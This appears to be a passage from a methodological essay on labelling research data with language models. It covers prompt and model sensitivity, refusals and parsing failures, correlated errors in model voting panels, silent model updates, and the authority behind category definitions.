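| Guidelines | a one-shot version and one refined over several rounds | refined version raised kappa between model and human labels by 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Human baseline | labellers who had only read the guidelines and labellers who had helped develop them | kappa among the latter was 0.1 to 0.4 higher |
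| Prompt | guidelines in the system or user prompt, with or without a persona or step-by-step reasoning | kappa varied by up to 0.11 within a model; no statistically detectable effect of placement |
| Model | seven models with the same guidelines | kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 on the most variable task, 0.50 to 0.58 on the least |

The four results come from separate comparisons, so they can't be added up to get a total error. The guideline comparison somewhat favors the refined guidelines, because the human labels used as the standard also followed them. The prompt comparison covers only one task, sorting business proposals. Still, the table suggests that a researcher with limited time should work on the definitions and try several models before polishing the prompt. No model was best on every task. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked first at detecting which product attributes a review mentions and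 last at spotting where a conversation breaks down.

All but one of these comparisons rely on agreement with human labels, and agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose the human labels are wrong at rate $e$, with errors spread evenly over the other categories, and there are $K$ categories. Cheng and colleagues show that the model's agreement with the human labels, $R$, depends on its agreement with the truth, $T$, as follows:

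$$R = \left(1 - e - \frac{e}{K-1}\right)T + \frac{e}{K-1} + J$$

$J$ is the extra agreement that arises when the model and the human choose the same label more often than the truth explains, for instance because they make the same mistakes. With two categories and a human error rate of 10%, measured agreement is $R = 0.8T + 0.1 + J$. If a new prompt raises true accuracy $T$ from 80% to 90% and $J$ stays the same, $R$ rises by 8 points. $R$ would rise by the same amount if $T$ stayed the same and $J$ rose by 0.08. Shared mistakes seem to have raised agreement when models classified what speakers in a dialogue intended. Most of the models agreed more with labellers who had only read the guidelines than with better-trained ones, probably because the models and the less-trained labellers missed the same unwritten distinctions.

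The label can also vary by chance, even with the prompt and model fixed. The temperature setting controls how the program picks a word from the model's probabilities. At 1 it draws at random in proportion to them, and at 0 it takes the most probable word. When Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, the probability of choosing plan A varied between 0.68 and 0.92, even at temperature 0, because of rounding and differences in hardware. The stored label would have been A every time at temperature 0, but B in between 8% and 32% of runs at temperature 1. If the probability had been near 0.5, the label could have changed at temperature 0 too.

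### Parsing, failed answers and refusals

The program must then turn the model's text into a label. Halterman and Keith used the first valid category name in the output as the label. For a sentence from a party manifesto that supported spending on education, Mistral-7B answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". A first-match rule stores this as welfare, though the codebook excludes education from the welfare category. With a codebook of 142 categories, 45% of the model's sampled answers broke the format rules, for example by giving several labels or inventing one, compared with 0% for a codebook of 12 categories and 2% for one of 8. Mistral-7B is small and old, and current models break format rules less often.

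The way a program handles unusable answers can affect the results more than how often they occur. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested several wordings of a prompt for multiple-choice questions. One wording lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models often kept writing until the length limit cut off their responses. With that wording excluded, the choice of prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. The missing instruction and the scoring rule would have caused this increase, but anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models' knowledge depended heavily on phrasing.

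Many pipelines drop failed answers. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked the output of other models. Failures left 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs without a label, and smaller models failed more often. Dropping failures can bias the results because refusals usually aren't random. For example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and the model refuses to label 200 of those and 90 of the rest. Dropping the refusals removes only 3% of the data, but lowers the measured share of hateful posts from 10% to 8.2%.

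Rules for excluding incomplete data can remove much more data than was missing. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to language models. In one condition, a Llama model refused 37 of 1,500 questions, or 2.5%. The paper excluded any questionnaire with fewer than 14 valid answers out of 16 for any trait, which removed 5 of the 15 questionnaires, a third of the data in that condition. A comparison condition had no refusals, so it lost no data.

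Finding refusals is itself a labelling task. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a filter that searched responses for phrases such as "I can't". At first it missed phrases written with a curly apostrophe, because its pattern used a straight one. The filter also matches these phrases anywhere in a response, so it would discard a long, useful answer with "I cannot" in the middle. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) suggests adding an "unk" category to the options, because refusals to classify are otherwise hard to recognise in free text.

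Another solution is to get the missing labels from a different model. In *RAW* (2026), a study of how users react to refusals, GPT-5.4 mini labelled conversations, but OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the calls. For those, the dataset stores the label from WildGuard, an open classifier. The conversations that triggered the filter therefore have labels from a different model than the rest, so *RAW* also repeats the analysis with WildGuard's labels throughout.

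Bozzolan and colleagues handle failures more transparently. If a model timed out on some websites, they calculated its score twice, counting those cases first as all correct and then as all wrong, and reported the range. One model's overlap ranged from 0.52 to 0.55, so the timeouts had little effect on its score.

### Merging categories

Researchers often merge categories that labellers confuse. In an invented example, a pipeline and human reference labellers both sort 100 news events about delivery robots into incidents (someone was harmed), hazards (someone was nearly harmed), and unrelated events.

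| | Pipeline: incident | Pipeline: hazard | Pipeline: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: incident | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Reference: hazard | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Reference: unrelated | 1 | 1 | 58 |

Merging incidents and hazards into one category, "relevant", changes the scores considerably:

| Categories | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, hazard, unrelated | 77% | 0.59 |
| Relevant, unrelated | 96% | 0.92 |

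The merged labels work well for finding news about robots causing injuries or near misses, but the pipeline cannot distinguish between the two. Of the 38 events that both the pipeline and the reference labels mark as relevant, it puts 19 in the right category, no better than a coin toss. A paper that reports only the merged labels' kappa of 0.92 omits this, and if the dataset keeps the original three categories, users may assume that the 0.92 applies to them.

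Merging can also make a category list look more complete than it is. Jaworski and Sutton tested their ten risk categories by having the model describe 100 passages in its own words. They grouped the resulting 107 different labels by hand into broad themes, and no theme fell outside their list. This is only weak support for the list, because a theme can always be made broad enough to include an unusual label. The same concern applies when a model groups the labels and names the groups, as in the study of instructions to coding agents, where a second model merged the categories the first had proposed. Users see only the group's name, which may fit the common cases without indicating that the group also contains rare ones.

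Rare categories also disappear when software combines labels from several passages into one. In the OECD's monitor, this happens when two vague articles outnumber the one that reports an injury. In the annual reports, each passage about AI risk is rated for how substantive it is, and the report gets its most common rating, with ties going to the higher one. A report with one substantive passage and two with the same lower rating doesn't count as substantive. Jaworski and Sutton found that 41.2% of reports in 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, and write that only 4.3% contained substantive disclosure. Under their rule, 4.3% is the share of reports in which "substantive" was the most common rating. The share with at least one substantive passage can't be lower and may be much higher.

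### Thresholds and votes

Some pipelines have the model score its confidence in each label and keep only labels above a cut-off. A lower cut-off keeps more true cases but also more false ones. Jaworski and Sutton keep every label with a confidence of at least 0.2 out of 1 and rely on strict definitions to keep out false positives. The low cut-off probably contributes to the surplus of labels, though how much depends on how many of them scored only slightly above it.

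Researchers can also use a model's confidence to choose which items other models should label. Cheng and colleagues took the best model for each task and sent the items it was unsure about to the second- and third-best models for a majority vote. A vote helps if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if they all fail on the same items, it stays at 80%. In the study, agreement with human labels kept rising as more items went to a vote when the task was to detect where a conversation breaks down. Voting made the labels worse when the task was to classify what speakers intended, apparently because the two additional models shared mistakes that the best model didn't make. On two other tasks, it was best to put only some of the items to a vote.

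Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Beyond Consensus*, all 14 models missed the same 26% of the invalid outputs, so no voting rule could have caught them. A rule requiring unanimity would have caught only 2% of the invalid outputs. Flagging an output whenever any model objected could have caught up to 74%, but would also have flagged many valid outputs, since the models were unanimous on only 58% of those.

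### Why more data can make the error bars worse

Choosing one prompt and one model adds uncertainty that the usual confidence interval ignores. Messing calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error", after a similar idea in survey research. Suppose a model scores $N$ items, and the researcher averages the scores over $V$ prompt wordings and $M$ models. Leaving out interactions and random noise between runs, the variance of the average is roughly

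$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M}$$

An ordinary confidence interval uses only the first term. As $N$ grows, that term shrinks towards zero and the other two stay the same. The interval becomes very narrow around the answer that this prompt and model give, but that answer may not be close to the average over other reasonable choices.

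For example, suppose individual items vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the choice of prompt and model shifts the average with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 100 items, a nominal 95% interval that ignores the variation from prompt and model still contains the target about 93% of the time. With 10,000 items, it does so only about 37% of the time. The estimate is more accurate with the larger sample, but the interval shrinks much faster than the actual error. In a hypothesis test, this can produce false findings.

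Messing showed this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Three models judged 4,676 pairs of answers, each using five prompt wordings. Nominal 95% intervals based on one model and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the average over all models and wordings only 78% of the time. Coverage stayed at 95% or above for intervals that included the missing terms.

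Averaging over the three models and five wordings also raised the labels' agreement with the human voters. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the models rated answers on a five-point scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they chose directly between the two answers.

The sources of variance depend on the task. On a safety benchmark, where models judged whether chatbot answers were acceptable, differences between the judging models accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. This is compatible with the swings of up to 85 points that Camuffo and colleagues found, because Messing's prompts all kept the same rubric and answer format, and most of the answers were clearly safe. Using three models and three prompts on this benchmark cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions gained only another 5%, at 120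 times the cost. Messing recommends a small pilot with several prompts and models to find out which is worth averaging over.

These intervals describe how much a result might change with other reasonable prompts and models, not how far it is from the truth. If every model in the panel mistakes near misses for injuries, the average will contain the same mistake.

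## What consistency does and does not show

Consistency is the usual argument for labelling with a language model, but people use the word for four different things.

| Sense | What one compares | Why wrong labels can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | one model's labels for the same item on repeated runs | the model repeats its mistake |
| Agreement between models | different models' labels for the same item | the models share the mistake |
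| Uniform application | how one rule is applied to all the items in a dataset | the rule is bad, or suits some items better than others |
| Stability over time | this year's and last year's labels for the same item | the mistake is as old as the pipeline |

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) treats variation within one model as a problem of replicability and variation across models as a problem of robustness.

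Accuracy is how often the labels match the correct ones, and it is different from all four kinds of consistency. Suppose a pipeline stores "incident" for every story about delivery robots that mentions a hospital. It gives the same labels on every run, treats all stories alike and will do the same next year. Another model may well associate hospitals with incidents too. But "incident" is the wrong label for a story in which the robot only broke down outside the hospital.

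Agreement with an expert's reference labels does not establish validity, the degree to which a label records the concept it is said to record. If the model and the expert both judge hazard by how alarming a news story sounds, their labels will match almost perfectly, but they will record the journalist's tone rather than the danger.

### The case for a consistent labeller

When several people label a dataset, they usually divide it up, and their labeling habits differ slightly. If one coder reads the stories from 2025 and a stricter one reads those from 2026, incidents appear to decline. One person's habits also shift with fatigue and with the examples they have already seen. A fixed model that gets each item in a separate request labels the ten-thousandth story under the same conditions as the first.

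The researcher can also rerun the model to relabel the whole dataset overnight after a change to the codebook, and a critic with access to the same model can repeat the work. This allows studies that would be impractical with people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score each of 977 Brazilian school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine models reached 0.80 on a standard measure of score reproducibility with a single reading, and the other three needed two.

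A consistent labeller's errors are also easier to study. If one model labels everything, people can check a random sample to learn what kinds of mistakes recur across the dataset. With twenty human coders, the same sample contains a mixture of twenty error patterns, and finding the coder who causes a problem requires a sample from each.

All this is a good reason to prefer a consistent labeller to an inconsistent one of equal accuracy, but a labeller's consistency does not show how accurate it is.

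### Repeating a label and taking a vote

Suppose three coders are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 0.94$$

Suppose a model labels 90% of items correctly and gives each item the same label on every run. Its accuracy stays at 90% however many runs are combined. The model is more accurate than any of the coders but less accurate than their vote, because the other coders usually outvote a coder's mistake, whereas every run of the model repeats the same mistakes.

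Real models vary somewhat between runs, so taking the majority label from repeated runs changes some labels. It moves each item towards the label the model gives most often, whether or not that label is correct. If a model labels an item correctly 70% of the time, the majority of three runs is correct 78% of the time, but if the model is correct only 30% of the time, the majority is correct 22% of the time.

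The essay scores show that reproducible scores can be far from accurate. On average, the most lenient model scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference and the harshest scored them 189 points below it, although all 12 models ranked the essays about equally well. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters. The raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15–33%. On three of the four sets, the best model's error was larger than the typical difference between the two raters, even with three readings averaged.

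Rewording the prompt between runs has the same limitation. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) raised average agreement to 0.95 by taking a vote over ten paraphrased prompts, but warns that this does not necessarily make the labels more correct.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the error that repetition removes from the error that remains. Fifteen small models made rough estimates of numerical quantities. Each model's repeated answers varied almost independently around its own average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, so averaging them cancels that variation. But different models' averages tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.83, or 0.60–0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. The models were estimating quantities rather than labelling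 data, but the same problem appears when models choose among categories.

### When different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models often agree simply by being right.

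| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, architecture. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the overlap would probably occur among people too. Shared errors affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause.

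Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap costs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority among 100 people. If $k$ voters' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent voters:

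$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent voters with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but identifying the best model requires human labels. The average model on the first dataset was right about 67.5% of the time, so a researcher without those labels is still better off using the vote than picking a model at random.

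Many of these items are ambiguous, and a model that departs from the majority of 100 people isn't always mistaken. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 2.0 votes on a different task with more clear-cut answers. Simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but that comparison favours people, because human majorities also set the standard.

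Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The errors had a correlation of 0.56, although the models come from three companies.

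Adding weaker models made the panel's votes more independent but did not reliably make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, which doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of these eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, less than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the eleven-model panel was right more often than the three-model panel (71.3% against 68.0%).

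A majority vote among models can be wrong even when some of them answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The majority did worse because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

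Some evidence also favours voting. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2024) pooled labels from four models on five subjective tasks in four languages and found the pooled labels substantially better than any single model's. The models were good at different tasks and languages, which is when voting should help. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on only 6 of 198 difficult science questions. At least four of those six were real shared errors, such as making the same simplifying assumption about how a wheel speeds up.

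*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), which uses a panel of models to score party manifestos, treats agreement among them as the sign of a well-identified estimate and divergence as a sign of uncertainty. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) warns that a panel of models cannot be read like a panel of independent experts. Kohli's figures give some support to both. Disagreement was a useful warning, since the models were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, compared with 63.1% when any of them dissented. But they were still wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous items, whereas nine independent voters of that quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

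Counting the votes as separate observations makes the problem worse. Hossain and colleagues had five small open models judge pairs of answers under two prompts, which gave ten votes per pair. They then repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one set of questions. In 28% of the samples, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did not. For some other sets of questions, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

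### When a steady error is harmless

Labels that are often wrong for individual items can still support a conclusion about the whole dataset. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models nearly empty prompts, such as "Actually,", and had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, label the topics of the 256,000 resulting texts. They had a Claude and a Gemini model relabel 32,768 of them. All three labels matched for only 63% of these texts. But in all three sets of labels, more than half of what the GPT-OSS models wrote was mathematics or programming, and the Llama models wrote the least of these.

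The trend held despite the disagreements between labels for two reasons. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as mathematics and computer science, and matter less when mathematics and programming are combined. The difference was also very large, with 52% of the GPT-OSS texts in the full dataset falling into those two categories, compared with 23% for the next family. Kwon and Zou checked their main labeller against people only roughly, on about 200 labels, so the evidence that the trend is real rests mostly on its size and on agreement between models.

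*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) reports a similar check, in which an open classifier's labels replaced GPT-4.1's. The estimated rise over time fell only from 1.15 to 1.09, and the main effects stayed in the same order. Contrasts between countries weakened more, which the paper attributes to roughly uniform errors by the less precise classifier.

Uniform errors preserve rankings. Suppose 10% of posts on forum A and 20% on forum B are hostile. On both forums, the model finds 80% of the hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will label 12.5% of A's posts and 20% of B's as hostile. The measured gap is 7.5 percentage points instead of 10, but B still ranks higher. When the error rates are the same on both forums, this ranking holds as long as the model is more likely to flag a hostile post than a harmless one.

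Now suppose that people on forum A tease each other in slang that the model misclassifies as hostile, so it wrongly flags 15% of the harmless posts there. The measured share for A rises to 21.5%, and A appears to be the more hostile forum. This is differential error, an error rate that differs between the groups being compared. It can be worse than random noise that affects both groups equally, because it can reverse a real difference or create a false one, rather than just making a real difference harder to see. Labelling more posts makes the false result look more certain but does not correct it.

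The same written rule can produce such errors. Sunkavalli tested 11 models on four sets of English essays, grouping the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the models' scores with the other rater's to rule out a statistical artefact. In two sets, all 11 models were relatively more generous to weak essays and harsher on strong ones. The third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth, of long narratives, mostly showed the reverse. The measured gap between a strong and a weak school could therefore be too small or too large, depending on the assignment.

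Even if each model gives the same ratings every time, a study's result can depend on which model is used. Economists have language models rate how exposed jobs are to AI, then relate the ratings to what happens in the labour market. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* reports that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 when three leading models used the same rubric. At the level of US counties, the estimated effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, and positive but not significant with another's.

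Rare categories are also vulnerable to consistent errors. If 100 of 10,000 stories describe incidents and the model wrongly adds 2% of the rest, the dataset gains 198 false incidents, nearly two for every real one. If the errors were independent between runs, a majority vote over three runs would leave about 12. If the model always misreads the same stories, all 198 remain, and because they resemble each other, they may look like a real type of incident. In Kohli's study, "contradiction" was the correct label for 16.5% of items, but the models chose it in 51% of their errors on items that all nine got wrong.

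### When the model changes

A constant labelling error can cancel out in a comparison between years, but only if the labelling pipeline doesn't change. The OECD's incident monitor replaced its older methods with language models in November 2024. If its count rises across that date, the rise may reflect a change in the world or in the labels. Distinguishing the two requires a set of events labelled with both the old and new methods.

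Such a switch can also happen without the researcher's knowledge. Many providers offer a model under both an alias, which they can point to a newer model, and the name of a fixed version, or snapshot. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) gives the examples of "gpt-4o", an alias, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", a snapshot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it changed across ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek documented these changes in its release notes, but a labelling script that used the name would have kept running without an error.

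Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" to mean a change that affects the system's behaviour and that the provider does not disclose. A new hidden instruction or safety filter can change the answers even if the model stays the same. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation but doesn't stop the provider from replacing the model. All nine providers they examined offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which version each alias currently stood for. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one described in its published evaluations.

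Even an announced upgrade can break a time series. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average essay score shifted in every pair. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised the average by 45 points, and moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. A school that made the second change between two equally good year groups would have seen its average fall by 133 points, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. That upgrade also moved the scores further from the human reference, from an average of 56 points too low to 189 points too low.

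The remedy is an overlap run, in which the old and new versions label the same items. For scores, the average difference estimates the shift. For categories, a table of old labels against new ones shows, for example, how many items changed from hazard to incident. In Sunkavalli's tests, comparing two versions on 20 essays usually detected four of the five shifts, while the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Calibrating each version against 100 essays with human scores removed the false 133-point drop on average, and 95% of individual calibrations came within 13 points.

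This corrects averages much better than individual labels, because a single correction can't fix an error that varies from essay to essay. One model was so harsh that 56% of all the essays failed by its scores but passed by the human reference. Correcting its average reduced that share to 10%, but another 16% of all the essays now passed by its scores and failed by the human reference, so about a quarter still had the wrong result.

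An overlap run also has to happen while both versions are available. A fixed version name prevents the provider from substituting a newer version unannounced, but the provider can still shut the model down. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks' notice for a preview version. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after scoring the Portuguese essays and before scoring the English ones, so there are no English scores from that model.

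Models with downloadable weights offer more protection, because a researcher can store a copy. Cheng and colleagues tested whether open models could serve as backups for commercial ones, and for every tested task on which a commercial model was best, they found at least one open model whose accuracy was not detectably different. This doesn't make the two interchangeable in a time series, because a modest difference can go undetected in a few hundred items, and two models with equal accuracy may make different mistakes. Renting an open model from a hosting company also brings back some of the uncertainty. The numerical precision at which a model runs can affect its answers, and Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts disclosed it for each model.

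If the original texts are still available, relabelling the entire series with one stored model avoids the break. The error rate may still drift, because the same model is applied to changing texts. A model trained in 2024 may mislabel texts that contain slang or product names from 2026, so a human check of a sample from the first year does not establish that the labels in the third year are accurate.

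## Who stands behind a label, and what human review adds

Even if a labelling pipeline is accurate and stable, people may still ask why they should accept its labels. If the maker of the delivery robot disputes the label "hazard", a good F1 score doesn't determine who may decide what counts as a hazard, or who will correct the database if the complaint is right.

A label's authority, meaning the grounds for accepting it, has three parts. Competence is the ability to apply the category correctly. A mandate is the right to interpret the category, including in cases its definition doesn't cover. Answerability means someone can give reasons for the label, consider challenges to it and correct it.

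Skill at labeling, authority to define the labels, and responsibility for the results don't always belong to the same person. A crowd worker may label hazards very well, but has no say over what "hazard" means and will have moved on to other work by the time anyone complains. A senior editor may have the authority to define the term and be responsible for the database, but be worse than her coders at spotting hazards.

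How much a mandate matters also depends on the category. Anyone competent can determine whether a mushroom is poisonous, with or without a mandate. If a codebook defines the category, its maintainers hold the mandate, while readers arguably hold it if the question is whether they find a comment insulting.

### A better labeller with a different definition

Suppose an organisation keeps a public count of protests, and its expert panel doesn't count pickets by striking workers. The panel and a model label the same 1,000 news reports, but the model does count pickets. By the panel's definition, 600 of the reports describe protests, and 60 of the other 400 describe pickets. The panel misses 25 protests and wrongly counts 25 other reports, so its total is still 600. The model makes only 5 mistakes of each kind by its own definition, and its total is 660.

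The model makes fewer errors than the panel under the model's own definition. Under the panel's definition, it also gets the 60 pickets wrong, which gives it about 70 errors to the panel's 50. If there were only 20 pickets, the model would have about 30 errors and would be more accurate than the panel under either definition. Its count would still be 20 too high, because its errors on pickets all raise the count, while the panel's errors cancel out. In a year with many strikes, the model's labels would show a rise in protests that the panel's definition doesn't support.

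So even a model that applies the panel's definition more accurately than the panel does lacks the mandate to set that definition. Its accuracy is a reason to trust it on whether a report describes a picket, but has no bearing on whether pickets should count as protests. The organisation can use the model and keep its own definition, for example by having the model label pickets as a separate category and leaving them out of the count. It could also adopt the broader definition, but it would then have to announce the change and relabel earlier years.

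The organisation that publishes the labels has to answer for them, whether a person or a model assigned them. If a nurses' union asks why its picket is missing from the dataset, the organisation can point to the rule, correct the entry or reconsider the rule. A model can give reasons too, even good ones, but it can't revise the dataset.

The example resembles a real case. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, included labour strikes and strikers' pickets in its 2021 rules but excluded them in 2024. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had models label 3,249 texts under both sets of rules. The share labelled as protests fell from 68.6% to 61.3% with Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and from 66.1% to 57.6% with Qwen 3.6, an open Chinese model. With Claude Sonnet 5, the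 share fell only from 72.0% to 70.3%, although a fifth of the individual labels changed.

### Definitions that are not fully written down

People with a mandate to define labels usually do so by writing a codebook, but the codebook may not contain everything they agreed on. *When F1 Is Not Enough* describes a codebook that sorts politicians' statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. The original team reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model that gets the codebook in a prompt is in the same position as the independent coders.

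Studies often don't publish their codebooks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats earlier studies with model labels, and most of those studies had not published theirs. For each one, the researchers read the article and then had GPT-5.5 help draft a codebook from it. The new labels therefore follow a definition that is partly a model's interpretation of what the original researchers meant.

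When a model and a reference label disagree, it helps to ask what it would take to settle the matter. *When F1 Is Not Enough* sorts disagreements into four groups:

| Source of the disagreement | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The model broke a clear rule | improve the model or the prompt |
| The reference label contradicts the written rule, or similar texts have different reference labels | re-examine the reference labels |
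| The rule is unclear or incomplete, but the existing definition shows how to repair it | revise the wording |
| The case needs a criterion that the definition doesn't contain | record it and leave the codebook alone |

Competent reviewers can handle every problem except a missing criterion, which has to come from someone with the authority to set it. In this procedure, reviewers look at five to ten documents for each type of error and revise a codebook entry only if the same flaw in its wording recurs in most of them. Without this limit, a researcher could keep adjusting the codebook until it matched whatever the model did.

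### Names and definitions in conflict

Even a complete codebook helps only if the labeller applies it. An accuracy score can't show whether a model does, because a category's name, its definition and any examples in the prompt normally all lead to the same answer. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made names and definitions conflict by putting each definition, unchanged, under the name of a different category. In a codebook on protests, the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally". If a news report then describes a march, a model that follows the definition answers "rally", while one that relies on the usual meaning of the names answers "march".

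Mishra and colleagues' audit builds on earlier tests by Halterman and Keith, who noticed that Mistral-7B had labeled one text "rally", a word in its first sentence, although the event clearly met the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Mishra and colleagues used the same three collections of political texts and ran Mistral-7B on 1,000 documents from each, under ten different rearrangements of the label names.

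| Texts | Categories | Kept the original label | Followed the new definition | Chose another category | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 55.8% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 20.9% | 12.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 30.3% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Picking categories evenly at random would match the new definitions 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, and Mistral-7B matched them at close to those rates. The new definitions still affected its answers, because most answers for the Pakistani reports and the manifestos matched neither the old label nor the new one. This suggests that the conflicting definitions disrupted the model's labeling more than they redirected it.

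Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training them further on thousands of texts with human labels. With the normal codebook, this raised F1 for both models on all three datasets. With the rearranged codebooks, the fine-tuned models kept the original labels more often than before, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The only reliable improvement in following the new definitions was 2.0 points, for Llama on the manifestos. On the protest texts, both models followed the new definitions less often than before.

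Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved accuracy by teaching the models to reproduce past labels. This works while the definitions stay the same. If the mandate-holder revises one, a model trained on the old labels may keep applying the old rule, and it would score highly for doing so if tested against old labels.

Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. When the prompt included labelled texts similar to the one in question, Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistani reports rose from 0.55 to 0.77. A vote among the labels of those examples, without a language model, achieved 93% of that gain. When the definitions had new names but the examples still had the old ones, F1 measured against the new definitions was about 0.02. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. Anyone who changes a codebook should therefore update the stored examples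 too.

### How far the audit applies to newer models

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are small and old by the standards of 2026. The largest model in the audit, Llama-3.3-70B from late 2024, followed the new definitions in 24.5% of cases on the protest texts and the Pakistani reports, and in none on the manifestos. It kept the original labels in 57.0%, 45.0% and 49.5% of cases, respectively. These figures, from only 200 documents per dataset and one rearrangement, suggest that a larger model's labels are less erratic, but not that they reliably follow the definitions.

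Other studies of older models have had similar results. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on labeling political events. A more detailed codebook raised average F1 from 0.457 to 0.633, but reversing the order of its entries changed 21.2% of the labels. Scores were also low when category names no longer matched their definitions, though this result is hard to interpret because the instructions still contained some of the old names.

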